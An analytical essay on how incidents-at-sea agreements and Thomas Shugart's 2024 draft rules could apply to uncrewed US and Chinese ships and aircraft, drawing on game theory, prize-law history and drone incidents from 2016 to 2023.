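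Prize law, like some modern rules, was also written for ships with people aboard who could carry out its duties. Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems*, a legal article about the US Navy's use of uncrewed surface craft, raises the question of how such a craft could fulfil the duty to help people in danger at sea. If an incidents agreement carried over such obligations unchanged, some uncrewed craft would break them, however well programmed the craft were.

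### Watching the craft instead of the code

Looking at an autonomous system from the outside doesn't reveal what its software will do, which makes an arms-control agreement on autonomous weapons hard to verify. Horowitz and Scharre argue that rules of conduct avoid this problem because other countries can see how the craft behaves without inspecting its software. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), drawing on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, describe a dilemma in which the openness that proves a state is complying may also expose weaknesses for a rival to exploit. Rules of conduct reduce this risk too, because a state whose drones only have to behave properly in view of others gives away relatively little.

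Horowitz and Scharre say that the advantage depends on how the parties write the rules, and they claim it mainly for peacetime and the period before a conflict. A software update shows why both qualifications matter. Suppose a navy's patrol drones have kept the agreed distance from foreign warships in 300 encounters. If the drones were breaking the rule 1 per cent of the time, the chance of 300 encounters without a violation would be only about 5 per cent, so a rival can be fairly confident that violations are rarer than that. If the owner then installs new software, those encounters become weak evidence of how the drones will behave, and the rival may not know that anything has changed.

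The rival would find out about a bad update only after the drones started to misbehave. That may be soon enough for a complaint at an annual review, but it may not be in a crisis, when an owner has the most reason to load different instructions. The parties could promise to announce major updates, but outsiders would have no way of knowing about one that an owner kept secret.

Compliance with a rule that applies only under attack is even harder to observe, because the only sure way to see how a drone responds to gunfire is to shoot at it. Even after a thousand uneventful patrols, an observer could not tell whether the drone would return fire, never fire, or fire as soon as a missile radar locked on to it. The owner could stage a demonstration for foreign officers, but the drones on patrol might carry different software. Observation therefore works well for rules on distances, speeds and lights,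 but badly for rules on the use of force, where a mistake would do the most damage.

Leys, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* (2020), suggests an "orange box" rule, named after the flight recorders on airliners. Before an autonomous weapon fires in anticipation of an attack, it would have to send the data behind its decision to a friendly system for storage. After an incident, this record could help with a problem Horowitz raises in 2026, that it is hard to convince anyone a software failure was really an accident. However, the weapon's owner would still control the record and could withhold it.

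At the March 2021 event, Toner described research into methods for checking a system without revealing its contents, and compared them to a sniffer dog that lets border agents check a suitcase without opening it. She said no great method existed yet. Kerstin Vignard of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research warned that a government that insisted on verification first would be waiting for years. Horowitz thought an unverified commitment could still be worth having. His example was the Biological Weapons Convention, which helped create a strong norm even though it has no verification system. He added that the lack of one had perhaps made violations more likely.

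### Self-enforcing rules and shooting second

Horowitz and Scharre consider rules ideal when they are self-enforcing, meaning that a violation harms the violator. This helps when outsiders cannot check compliance, because each side has its own reason to comply. Their two examples from the law of war are the ban on perfidy, such as pretending to surrender in order to attack, and the ban on giving "no quarter", or refusing to take prisoners. Faking surrender teaches the enemy to ignore white flags, and killing prisoners gives the enemy a reason to fight to the end. Soldiers still commit both crimes, partly because those who gain from them in the moment are often not the ones who suffer the consequences later.

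A drone might broadcast a false malfunction signal to get close to a warship. The trick might work once, but afterwards warships would be more likely to shoot at drones that really had malfunctioned, including those of the country that cheated.

A country can start following some rules without an agreement. Horowitz and Scharre compare a public declaration about a country's own drones to a driver announcing that he will keep to the right and advising others to do the same. Shugart similarly told Breaking Defense in 2024 that clear public rules would benefit the United States even if no other country followed them. He said they would be a small burden because the United States would probably program its craft that way anyway.

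A declaration must also be believable. Horowitz and Scharre argue that it would not be credible for a state to claim it had built a "dead hand", a system that would start a war in response to some act and that no leader could stop. A leader would have strong reasons to keep a hidden way of stopping it, and rivals would know that.

The declaration that the 2021 proposal discusses at most length is a warning that an autonomous craft will defend itself if fired on. The proposal pairs this with a "shoot-second" posture, under which the craft never fires first. If every country adopted both, no autonomous craft would start a fight, and anyone who attacked one would know what to expect. The proposal suggests that this could be stable. Navies already let the captains of crewed ships fire in self-defence, but the proposal notes that a captain can judge whether an attack is really happening.

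Software can get that judgement wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that each craft mistakenly concludes that it is under fire once in every 10,000 encounters. If two such craft meet 1,000 times, there is about an 18 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. The mistaken craft would then open fire and the other would return fire, both as programmed. Each government's records might show that the other side had shot first. Scharre had already written in his book *Army of None*, in a passage Leys quotes, that a robot limited to self-defence could still fire when humans wished it had not.

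It is also unclear what should count as the first shot. In 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and collided with it (CNAS 2024), but did not open fire. Jamming, ramming and dazzling with lasers raise the same question. A broader definition would protect drones from more kinds of harassment but give the software more occasions to make a mistake.

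Leys proposes a stricter version for swarms, which are large groups of coordinating drones that can lose some members and continue their mission. For example, a missile battery's radar might lock on to a swarm patrolling a disputed border, and the swarm might calculate that a missile would destroy between 5 and 10 per cent of its drones. Under Leys's rule, the drones could evade the missile but could not fire back until it had exploded. This removes most false alarms, because wreckage is better evidence than a radar reading. Leys makes an exception for attacks that threaten human life. The exception is hard to object to morally, but it brings back the problem of judgement in the cases with the most at stake, because the software would have to recognise both the attack and the people in danger.

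### When keeping the rule pays

Whether a rule enforces itself depends on what each side gains by keeping or breaking it. The two tables below illustrate this with made-up numbers, and only their relative size matters. Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second.

**Illustrative payoffs when both sides gain by keeping the rule**

| | B keeps the rule | B breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the rule** | 3, 3 | 0, 1 |
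| **A breaks the rule** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

For example, A and B might each have drones patrolling the same strait under a rule to hold fire unless the other side shoots. If both keep the rule, both patrols continue and each side gets a payoff of 3. If only A breaks it, A destroys a cheap drone but loses a quiet patrol and invites reprisals, for a payoff of 1. As long as A expects B to keep the rule, A does better by keeping it too.

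But if A expects B to shoot, A does better by shooting too, because it gets 1 instead of 0. So even a self-enforcing rule depends on each side's confidence that the other will follow it. With these numbers, A should hold fire if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that B will too. An agreement, a public declaration or a record of good conduct can all raise that estimate, which is a reason to write the rule down even if no one can enforce it.

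The required confidence rises steeply when lives are at stake. If A is a crewed ship and a surprise attack would leave it with −10 instead of 0, it needs to be about 85 per cent sure that B's drone will hold fire. B, which risks only the drone, still needs to be just over a third sure that A will. A rule that is acceptable between two drones may therefore be too risky for a crewed ship that meets a drone.

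**Illustrative payoffs when a side gains by breaking the rule**

| | B keeps the rule | B breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the rule** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A breaks the rule** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The only change is that a side that breaks the rule while the other keeps it now gets 5 instead of 1. This undermines the rule, because each side now gets more by breaking it, whatever the other does. Both end up with 1, although both would have preferred 3. Better communication does not solve this, because each side would still want to break the rule even if it were certain that the other would keep it.

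Horowitz and Scharre use prize law in the First World War as their example of a rule that failed in this way. A naval vessel had to stop and search a merchant ship and provide for its crew's safety, according to 1914-1918-online's *Submarines and Prize Law*. A surface warship could take the crew aboard or send some of its own sailors to bring the captured ship into port. A submarine had little room for prisoners and few sailors to spare, and it had to surface, where it was slow and easily damaged. When German submarines followed the rules, according to Heritage Calling (2017), they surfaced, searched the ship and gave its crew time to reach the lifeboats before sinking it. Britain made surfacing more dangerous by arming many merchant ships and sending out decoys with hidden guns.

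Attacking without warning removed that danger. Germany tried it in 1915 but drew back, largely for fear of bringing the United States into the war. It resumed unrestricted attacks on 1 February 1917, and by April its submarines were sinking an average of 167 merchant ships a month. The threat of American entry had reduced what Germany could gain by breaking the rule, but it lost its effect once German leaders decided they could win before American help arrived in strength. Governments reaffirmed the old rule for submarines in a protocol signed in London in 1936, but the main naval powers abandoned it again in the Second World War.

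Scharre and Lamberth (2022) argue that the success of limits on weapons depends on how desirable and how feasible they are, and that desirability includes a weapon's military value weighed against how horrible people find it. Like an incidents agreement, prize law regulated how submarines could be used rather than banning them, but a submarine that obeyed it lost most of its military value, so rules of conduct are not necessarily easier to keep than bans.

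### What decides the outcome for drones

The submarine case suggests first asking what a craft would lose by following a rule. A surface patrol drone loses little by showing lights and staying 500 metres from foreign warships. An uncrewed submarine that had to broadcast its position would lose the concealment that makes it useful. So marking rules for underwater craft are likely to fail for much the same reason as prize law did, even if similar rules work on the surface.

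How much a side gains by shooting first also matters. Shooting down a lone surveillance drone is hardly worth an international incident. But if the drone is finding targets for a missile force, an opponent that expects war could gain a great deal by destroying it early. With no crew aboard, the owner risks less by waiting, but the opponent also risks less by attacking.

The consequences of a violation also depend on whether others would notice it. On the surface or in the air, cameras and radar will often show who was responsible. But an underwater vehicle may disappear without its owner ever learning whether a rival took it or a pump failed.

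Repeated encounters can give each side a reason to keep a rule even when it would gain from a single violation. In the second table, a side that breaks the rule gains 2 now, but if the other side then stops cooperating for good, the violator loses 2 in every later encounter. With those numbers, keeping the rule is the better choice as long as each encounter has at least an even chance of leading to another. Peacetime patrols that meet every week easily satisfy that condition, as did the American and Soviet fleets.

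Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, expect autonomous weapons to make crises less stable and escalation more likely, and they conclude that the weapons themselves deserve a critical stance. An incidents agreement would not remove that danger. Horowitz wrote in 2026 that it would work best in peacetime, when it could prevent some of the collisions and misread manoeuvres that might start a crisis. Once a crisis had begun, a government that thought war was days away would have much less reason to care about next month's patrols. Both sides would also have more to gain from breaking the rules and less time to find out whether the other still meant to keep them.

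## The 2024 draft rules for US and Chinese uncrewed ships and aircraft

Horowitz and Scharre did not draft the rules for their proposed incidents agreement. Thomas Shugart, a retired submarine officer, proposed provisions for the United States and China in a March 2024 CNAS report. He started from rules that both countries already accept, because he thinks amending those is more likely to succeed than creating an entirely new agreement. Negotiators would not have to argue again about what counts as safe conduct.

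Shugart's provisions apply to craft at sea and in the air, whether software or a remote pilot controls them. They also cover loitering munitions, because these are becoming harder to distinguish from other drones. Shugart expects drones to encounter crewed ships and aircraft at least as often as they encounter each other, and he thinks encounters with crewed craft may matter more because people could die. He wanted measures that could take effect within five to fifteen years, with the simplest in place around 2029 and the most ambitious around 2039.

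### What the two countries had already agreed

The international regulations for preventing collisions at sea (COLREGS) date from 1972 and apply to nearly everything afloat, including warships. They determine which of two vessels on crossing courses must give way, and prescribe lights, sound signals and lookouts. In the preamble to the Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior for Safety* (2014), the American and Chinese militaries recognise that the regulations apply to all vessels under their flags, naval ships included.

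The US and Chinese militaries signed their first agreement, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, in Beijing on 19 January 1998, according to a paper from the Institute of Regional Studies. It set up regular meetings at which officers discuss safety at sea and in the air, but it has no rules on how captains should manoeuvre.

In April 2014 the navies of the western Pacific, including those of the US and China, met in the Chinese port of Qingdao and adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES), which is not legally binding. gCaptain's *Pacific Accord on Maritime Code Could Help Prevent Conflicts* describes a draft obtained by Reuters as a handbook for ships and aircraft that meet unexpectedly. Crews fire green, yellow or red flares depending on the situation and use a fixed list of English terms to talk to each other.

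The 2014 memorandum came in November, after a Chinese fighter intercepted an American P-8 patrol aircraft over the South China Sea that August in a way that Washington called dangerous. According to *When Eagle Meets Dragon*, the intercept led to eight weeks of negotiation, with five week-long meetings. The memorandum lists what commanders should do and avoid near the other side's forces, and it borrows heavily from COLREGS and CUES. A supplement with rules for encounters between aircraft followed in September 2015. At the meetings set up by the 1998 agreement, officers review how both sides are carrying out the memorandum, as U.S. Indo-Pacific Command reported of the 2024 talks.

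### Where the existing rules fail for uncrewed craft

In *Uncrewed but Confident*, a War on the Rocks article summarising his work, Shugart (2024) finds gaps in all of these texts except the 1998 agreement, which has no rules of manoeuvre to amend. The most basic gap is in the definitions. The 2014 memorandum appears to exclude uncrewed warships, much as the 1972 US–Soviet agreement does. CUES also leaves uncrewed vessels out of its definition of a warship, although it mentions uncrewed aircraft.

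This is awkward for the United States, which claims the rights of a ship for its uncrewed vessels. According to Global ECCO, such craft may "exercise any internationally lawful use of the seas" under the US Navy's 2022 legal handbook, and Navy policy gives sovereign immunity to state-owned ships on non-commercial government service. Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand take a broadly similar view, and Britain registered 23 uncrewed craft as vessels in 2021. But agreement among these five allies is not a worldwide consensus, and China could accept the American legal position in general while still insisting that the 2014 memorandum be read according to its own definitions.

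COLREGS apply more readily to uncrewed craft, because they define a vessel as any watercraft "used or capable of being used as a means of transportation on water". An uncrewed patrol ship very probably qualifies. If so, it must keep out of the way of other ships when the rules require it, and they must do the same for it. It is less clear whether a small underwater glider that carries only its own instruments qualifies.

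But COLREGS also require every vessel to keep a proper lookout "by sight and hearing" at all times. According to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*, an uncrewed vessel by definition cannot post round-the-clock lookouts. The lawyers at Global ECCO, however, argue that a remote operator who watches the sensor feeds might count as a lookout, since sailors have long "seen" by radar and "heard" through loudspeakers. Courts have nonetheless ruled that overreliance on technology is not good seamanship, and they would probably hold the operator to the same standard as a sailor on the bridge. The argument for a remote lookout does not apply if the vessel is sailing on software alone, with nobody watching the feeds.

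The agreements also depend on somebody answering on the usual radio frequencies, but an uncrewed craft may not have the equipment to do so. Under the memorandum, commanders should not shine lights at another ship's bridge or lasers at its personnel. It has no guidance against blinding a drone's sensors, interfering with its systems or jamming its control link, although these acts are as dangerous for an uncrewed vessel as dazzling the helmsman is for a crewed one.

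Under the memorandum, neither side should board or salvage the other's military vessels or aircraft without explicit consent. Whether this protects a drone again depends on the definitions. The question arose in practice in December 2016, when a Chinese navy ship seized an American underwater glider in the South China Sea. In *China and US 'need rules' for underwater drone clashes*, analysts told Huang that the two countries needed to discuss how to handle such clashes.

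The 2015 supplement on aircraft assumes a crew throughout. Under one clause, quoted in The Himalayan Times' *China, US stress good manners in avoiding aerial incidents*, aircrew should refrain from "uncivil language or unfriendly physical gestures". The provisions on avoiding collisions matter more for drones, but Shugart finds them ambiguous for uncrewed aircraft and of little help when two drones meet.

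It is up to international bodies to close some of these gaps. COLREGS need new language on lights and sound signals, distress signals, the duties of a ship's master when no master is aboard, and the responsibility of remote operators. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has been working on a code for autonomous ships. When Shugart wrote, the IMO planned voluntary guidance for 2025 and mandatory rules for 2028. In June 2025, its safety committee moved adoption of the voluntary code to May 2026 and aimed for a mandatory code that would take effect in January 2032. The code is for merchant cargo ships, so it will not bind navies, though it can give them a model. A navy that waits for civilian regulators to settle the matter may wait for most of the fifteen years that Shugart had in mind.

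### What an outsider can check

Because the United States and China trust each other so little, Shugart wants each side to be able to check for itself that the other is following the rules. If a rule covers something hidden, suspicion of cheating can do as much damage as cheating. His CNAS report therefore sorts the features of uncrewed craft by whether the other side can observe them.

| Feature | Can an outsider check it? | Why |
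|---|---|---|
| Position, speed and altitude | Yes, if the craft is observable | Radar and cameras show them |
| Everyday conduct near other craft | Yes | Other crews see whether it follows the agreed rules |
| Markings and lights | Yes | They are visible |
| Voice warnings and digital position broadcasts | Yes | Other sensors can confirm the position |
| Whether it is armed, and with what | For some craft | Some weapons are visible from outside |
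| Whether software or a remote pilot is in control | Hardly | The craft looks the same |
| How it will respond to an attack or a close approach | Hardly | The instructions are in its software or its operator's training |
| How its government would react to losing it | Hardly | Intentions are hidden and can change |
| Who owns it, and whether a contractor runs it | Hardly | Many states buy the same models, and navies hire private operators |
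| How many are in an area | Hardly | Many are small, and some are built to avoid detection |
| Whether it carries a nuclear weapon | Hardly | A look at the outside may not settle it |

The test explains why the draft covers radio frequencies, sensors and safe flying but not when a drone may shoot. Shugart says outsiders can hardly check a rule on shooting, like the "shoot-second" promise in the 2021 proposal. Militaries also have a reason to keep such a rule secret. A rival may provoke a drone to see how it reacts, which Shugart calls collecting "stimulative intelligence". If the rule were published, the rival could learn this without provoking the drone.

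Some of his own measures would be hard to verify. He recommends banning nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed craft, even though he lists nuclear cargo among the things that are difficult to check. An expert he interviewed added that Pentagon policy is not to discuss whether a particular ship carries nuclear weapons. The ban may still be worth having without verification if neither government wants to put a nuclear weapon on a craft that a rival might jam or steal, because neither would then have much reason to cheat.

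A government could falsely signal that a craft is out of control to disown deliberate harassment, just as it could falsely mark a craft as autonomous, because only the owner knows whether the signal is true. The rule would work better if the owner also had to do something visible, such as stop the craft or let the other side keep it at a distance. However, a craft that is truly out of control may be unable to stop.

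### Three stages

Shugart arranges his measures in stages, each building on the one before. The United States can carry out the first stage without China.

The United States would declare that its uncrewed vessels and aircraft will follow the 2014 memorandum, the 2015 supplement and CUES as if they had crews. Allies and partners that have adopted CUES would make matching declarations about it. Shugart suggests Australia, Canada, France, Indonesia, Japan, New Zealand, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea. He draws on research by Martha Finnemore and Duncan Hollis into how norms for cyberspace take hold. A practice that a few important states adopt early can come to look like the standard, and states that don't adopt it risk looking like rogues. He admits that an American-led declaration might also make China more suspicious.

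American and Chinese officers would then use their existing meetings to make minimal amendments that extend the agreements explicitly to uncrewed craft. Each side would also state that it will follow current international guidance as far as practicable until the IMO and its aviation counterpart revise their rules. The amendment should be simple to draft. The Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior for Safety* (2015) lets the parties change its annexes or add new ones by mutual consent. They did both in 2015, when they added the air-to-air rules as a third annex and put new terms into the first. They could add a definition that includes uncrewed craft in the same way.

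**Fuller measures.** The last stage needs a longer negotiation. The list that CNAS (2024) gave in its announcement, together with two measures that Shugart describes in his article, comes to this:

- Uncrewed craft would have working radio frequencies on which crewed ships and aircraft could reach them, as far as feasible.
- Neither side would blind the other's navigation and collision-avoidance sensors or its control and communication systems.
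- Uncrewed aircraft would fly in a way that minimises hazards to other aircraft.
- An owner would tell the other side when a craft had "gone rogue", meaning that nobody had effective control of it any longer.
- The parties would define types of area in which uncrewed craft would operate only unarmed.
- Neither side would use uncrewed ships, aircraft or submarines to carry or launch nuclear weapons.
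- Either side could exempt uncrewed craft from all of these measures except the nuclear ban, at any time and for as long as it needed to.

Under Shugart's proposal, the two governments would agree beforehand on the types of area that should be unarmed, and one or both militaries would name the actual places when tensions rose. Shugart does not expect them to agree on a permanent map. Waiting to name the places avoids the argument over sovereignty that a fixed boundary would start, but it leaves the most delicate step until tensions are already high.

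The right to suspend applies at every stage. It makes the rules easier to sign, because neither military has to fear that they will bind it in a war. Shugart also favors it because it preserves the option of shooting down a drone in a crisis, which lets a government show resolve without killing anybody. He thinks uncrewed craft may therefore act as a "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation, and a simulated crisis at CNAS reinforced this view. He values the measures chiefly for ordinary times, when they might keep a crisis from starting.

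Openly suspending the rules also does less harm than secretly breaking them, because the side that suspends has not lied and both sides can return to the rules afterwards. Still, if China suddenly exempted all its drones, American commanders might reasonably think it was preparing to fight. The militaries would also name unarmed areas in periods of tension, when suspension is most likely, so one side might announce an area on the same day that the other withdrew its drones from the rules. The short public descriptions of the measures do not resolve that conflict.

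The maritime meetings, the forum for the second stage, were suspended when Shugart was writing. China had broken them off after December 2021, and they resumed in early April 2024, little more than a week after his report came out. They have continued since, including in Honolulu in November 2025, according to DVIDS's *The United States Indo-Pacific Command hosted representatives from the People's Liberation Army* (2025), and again on 28 and 29 May 2026. China Daily, citing the Chinese navy, reported that the two sides assessed at the May meeting how they had carried out the 2014 rules since the 2025 meeting. The brief notice from U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2026) does not mention uncrewed craft.

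### An encounter in the South China Sea

Suppose a medium-sized US Navy uncrewed vessel is heading north at 10 knots through waters that China claims and the United States regards as high seas. The Cipher Brief describes these vessels as less than 200 feet long and under 500 tons, with surveillance as an initial focus. A Chinese destroyer, many times heavier, approaches from the west at 20 knots on a collision course. When the two are six nautical miles apart, they are about sixteen minutes from colliding.

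COLREGS already require the destroyer to keep clear, because the American vessel is on its starboard side. The American vessel should hold its course and speed until it is evident that the destroyer is not keeping clear. The Chinese captain calls by radio, using phrases from CUES. If a remote operator answers, the meeting may go much as it would between two crewed ships. If no one replies, the captain cannot tell whether the operator is ignoring the call, the link has failed, or the vessel has no suitable radio.

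The captain decides to hold course and see what the vessel does. At half a mile, about eighty seconds remain before a collision. The American software turns the vessel away, and the destroyer passes 100 metres ahead of it. The captain has broken COLREGS, but the extra protections of the 2014 memorandum do not seem to apply. A sailor then points a laser at the vessel's cameras while the destroyer jams its satellite link. Because the vessel has no crew on its bridge whom the laser could dazzle, the memorandum does not clearly forbid either act.

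Without its link, the vessel follows the instructions its owner loaded for that situation. It might circle, stop or head for home. If it stops, the Chinese crew may treat it as a derelict and tow it. Washington would call this the seizure of a sovereign vessel, and Beijing could reply that the ban on boarding and salvage covers only military vessels as the memorandum defines them. Officers could take up the dispute at their next meeting, perhaps months later.

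The first stage of Shugart's plan would change only the American side of this encounter. The American vessel would follow published rules, so a destroyer captain who had read them would know roughly what to expect. That could prevent trouble if the captain had come close out of confusion. But the captain would have no new duties and could still use the laser and the jammer.

Once the two governments amended the memorandum, the destroyer would have to give the uncrewed vessel as much room as a crewed warship, and the ban on boarding and salvage would clearly cover it. Under the fuller measures, the captain would have a frequency for reaching the vessel or its operator, and both the laser and the jamming would be violations. If the link failed for some other reason, the vessel or its owner could report the loss of control, and a careful captain would stay away instead of testing the vessel.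 If either military had designated the area for unarmed drones, the captain could also check for weapons on deck, but not for a launcher inside the hull.

Even the full set would leave the captain unsure whether the vessel might shoot if its software classified the situation as an attack. Amending CUES would also do little about the Chinese coastguard, which could harass the vessel in the destroyer's place. *Code for unplanned encounters at sea and its practical limitations* points out that CUES applies only to naval vessels and aircraft, while most incidents in the East and South China Seas involve civilian law enforcement. The draft would help most when the captain wanted to avoid an incident. A captain with orders to drive the vessel off could still do so, though the United States would then have a clearer violation to protest.

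### China's record of compliance

Chinese captains and pilots have often behaved in ways that existing rules forbid. The 1998 agreement did not prevent a Chinese fighter from colliding with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft in 2001. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American aircraft had to land on Hainan Island, where China held its crew. After another confrontation in the South China Sea in March 2009, the Federation of American Scientists judged the agreement "evidently inadequate" in *Incidents at Sea* and called for one closer to the US–Soviet agreement.

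The 2014 memorandum was supposed to be that improvement. Zhou Bo, the Chinese officer whom Horowitz and Scharre later cited, was hopeful but guarded about it. In *A Good Beginning, But Only Halfway Done* (2015), he wrote that the two militaries had managed to conclude confidence-building measures for the first time. But in 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of the US destroyer *Decatur* in the South China Sea, and in June 2023 a Chinese warship cut across the path of the *Chung-Hoon* in the Taiwan Strait. The Center for Maritime Strategy found it ironic that Xi Jinping had once championed the memorandum.

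The record in the air is worse. The Pentagon counted more than 180 coercive and risky intercepts of American aircraft between 2021 and 2023, more than in the previous decade, according to MilitarySpot's *U.S., Chinese Military Officials Resume Talks*. The count does not adjust for the number of American flights, and it relies on the Pentagon's own judgement of what was risky. Even so, these limitations probably do not explain such a large increase under an agreement meant to prevent this behaviour.

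The same officials said in April 2024 that unsafe behaviour towards American forces had declined over the previous several months. Chinese conduct seems to have followed decisions in Beijing about relations with Washington. The earlier increase overlapped with the suspension of the maritime meetings, which might suggest that the meetings had been restraining Chinese crews, but the decline began before the meetings resumed, and the text of the memorandum was the same throughout.

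Analysts at the National Defense University's Institute for National Strategic Studies reached a similar view before the 2014 memorandum. They argued that the rules at sea were adequate and that China chose when to ignore them. China regards military surveillance in its exclusive economic zone as hostile and illegal, and it harasses American ships and aircraft to make that surveillance more difficult and risky. The Diplomat's *The US-China MOU on Air and Maritime Encounters* (2014) welcomed the memorandum but expected incidents to continue because the two governments still disagreed about the underlying question. The Brookings scholar Michael O'Hanlon, quoted by Marine Link, said that rules such as CUES could avert accidents caused by reckless or overly assertive captains but were not designed for much more.

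This explanation suggests that China would be reluctant to accept Shugart's draft. If China wants to stop American surveillance, its captains have the most reason to harass surveillance drones. Harassing a drone is also less risky than harassing a crewed craft, since there is no American aboard who could be killed. Giving these drones the protection of a crewed ship would require Beijing to give up a form of pressure just as it becomes safer to use.

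Shugart does not dispute the record. He thinks Chinese officials deliberately raise the perceived risk to discourage American operations near China. In his CNAS report, he also warns that in a crisis, a government might treat the violation of a rule as justification for hitting back harder, so an agreement that both sides break could leave them worse off than no agreement.

### What the India–China border agreements add

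Shugart also draws evidence about compliance from the agreements India and China signed on their Himalayan border from 1993 onwards. The 1996 agreement barred troops from opening fire within two kilometres of the Line of Actual Control, the disputed line that separates the two sides' forces, and both governments agreed to limit their forces nearby. For more than two decades there were standoffs and scuffles but very few deaths.

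Indian and Chinese soldiers fought in the Galwan valley in June 2020, after both armies had reinforced the border. Twenty Indians and at least four Chinese died, apparently without a shot being fired. The ban on shooting held, but the limits on forces had failed. Violations of either rule were fairly easy to detect, so Shugart's test of verifiability does not explain why only one held. A more likely reason is that a soldier who raised a rifle would have drawn fire at once, whereas a government that moved in more troops gained an advantage before the other could respond.

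The ban weakened afterwards. In September 2020, each army accused the other of firing warning shots, the first gunfire on that border in decades. In March 2024, Shugart wrote for CNAS that some Indians considered the agreements nearly meaningless because both sides now violated them regularly. He concluded that breaching one provision can reduce trust and undermine the rest. In October 2024, the two governments agreed on new patrolling arrangements, and their troops pulled back from the last two points of confrontation.

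The Himalayan case suggests that some of the draft's provisions for drones would be more likely to hold than others. Two ships that steer too close may both be damaged, so each captain has a reason to keep clear, though a weaker one if the other craft is small and uncrewed. A ship that jams a drone runs almost no immediate risk, so the ban on jamming is likely to be among the first provisions to fail. If Shugart is right about how breaches spread, its failure could discredit the rest.

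### Whether to go ahead without China

Shugart replies that the United States should adopt the rules even if China refuses them or signs and then cheats. The rules would burden the United States little, and he told Breaking Defense that a declaration by the United States and its partners would set the terms of the debate and put pressure on Beijing. It would also keep American drones from adding to the confusion, so there would be fewer accidents overall even if Chinese drones behaved recklessly.

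Simple arithmetic supports the comparison for true accidents. If each side's craft made a dangerous error in 2 per cent of encounters, independently of the other's, about 4 per cent of encounters would involve at least one error. If the United States eliminated its own errors, the figure would fall to 2 per cent even if China's error rate stayed the same. This reasoning does not apply to deliberate harassment, which better American conduct does nothing to reduce.

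Predictability may encourage harassment. If captains know that an American drone will always turn away from a ship that steers at it, they can herd it out of an area without firing or jamming. Washington could respond to repeated abuse by using its right to suspend the declaration, but that would give up some of the moral pressure the declaration was meant to create. It might be better for the declaration to promise safe distances and clear signals without promising that a drone will leave.

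There is therefore a fairly strong case that the first stage would help avoid accidents, but little reason to expect it to change Chinese behaviour. The later stages depend on Beijing deciding that it has something to lose, which could happen as China sends more drones into waters where other navies can blind, jam or collect them. Shugart expects the negotiation to be "a tough slog" in which China may be of little help, but he thinks it is worth having concrete proposals ready for a better time.

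## Drone incidents and a simulated South China Sea crisis

American forces lost drones to China in 2016, Iran in 2019 and Russia in 2023. None of the losses led to war. In each case the drone had not malfunctioned and foreign forces acted against it on purpose, so these incidents are mostly useful for judging what rules can do about deliberate acts. Malfunctions did occur in US Navy tests off California in 2025, but those tests involved no foreign forces.

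### The underwater glider, 2016

On 15 December 2016 the *Bowditch*, an American naval survey ship with a civilian crew, was recovering two underwater gliders about 50 nautical miles off Subic Bay in the Philippines. The gliders were small, slow and unarmed, and the Pentagon said they were measuring water temperature and salinity. A Chinese navy rescue ship that had been following the *Bowditch* lowered a boat and took one of them. By the American account, the *Bowditch*'s crew radioed to ask for it back, and the Chinese crew acknowledged the call but sailed away with the glider.

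Washington called the glider a sovereign American vessel and demanded its return. China's defence ministry said its sailors had found an unidentified device and picked it up to keep it from endangering passing ships. The ministry also objected to American military surveys in waters off China, which suggests another motive for taking the glider. The two governments settled the matter directly, and on 20 December the Chinese navy returned the glider to an American destroyer near the site of the seizure.

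Shugart's amendment is meant to bring uncrewed craft clearly under the 2014 memorandum's rule against salvage. Clear markings would also have made it harder for the Chinese navy to say it did not know what it had found. But if the American account of the radio call is right, the crew knew whose glider it was before leaving. In that case, a better rule would have given Washington stronger grounds for protest and perhaps a faster return of the glider, though the Chinese navy would still have had time to examine it.

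### The Global Hawk, 2019

On 20 June 2019 an Iranian missile shot down a US Navy RQ-4 Global Hawk near the Strait of Hormuz. The surveillance drone had about the wingspan of a Boeing 737 and cost some $130 million. The two governments never agreed on where it had been. The United States said it was in international airspace, about 34 kilometres from the Iranian coast. Iran said it had entered Iranian airspace with its identification equipment switched off and had ignored warnings.

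President Trump approved strikes on Iranian radars and missile batteries, then called them off. He said he had learned that about 150 people might die, which he considered disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. He also said that a person aboard would have made "a big, big difference". The United States responded with a cyberattack instead, as the MIT political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg notes in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) concludes that the incident could easily have started a wider war, and that it did not because the aircraft was a drone. The lack of casualties clearly mattered to Trump, but it did not guarantee restraint, since he had first approved an attack.

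Iran may have made a similar calculation. A commander of its Revolutionary Guards said an American P-8 patrol aircraft with 35 people aboard had been flying near the drone, and that Iran had chosen not to shoot at the plane. If that is true, shooting down the drone was a less dangerous way for Iran to show resolve, and having that option may have made Iran more willing to shoot at all.

Trump at first suggested that an Iranian officer might have fired by mistake, which would have given both governments a way to play the incident down. Iran instead said it had fired deliberately to defend its territory. Such an explanation only works if the side that caused the damage wants to use it, and a hotline or consultation clause would not have changed that.

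The United States and Iran had no incidents agreement, and rules on safe manoeuvring would not have addressed their dispute, which was about a boundary. A duty to broadcast the drone's position might have helped more, because a record received by both sides at the time would have narrowed the disagreement. However, a military that sends a drone to watch another country's coast often prefers not to reveal the drone's position.

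### The Reaper, 2023

On 14 March 2023 two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea. A Reaper costs about $30 million, half as much as a fighter jet, according to the Hoover Institution at Stanford University. The American military said the fighters harassed the drone for more than half an hour, dumping fuel on it and flying in front of it, until one struck its propeller. Its operators had to bring it down in international waters. Russia denied any contact. It said the drone had been flying with its transponder off, had entered an area Russia had closed because of the war in Ukraine, and had lost control after a sharp manoeuvre.

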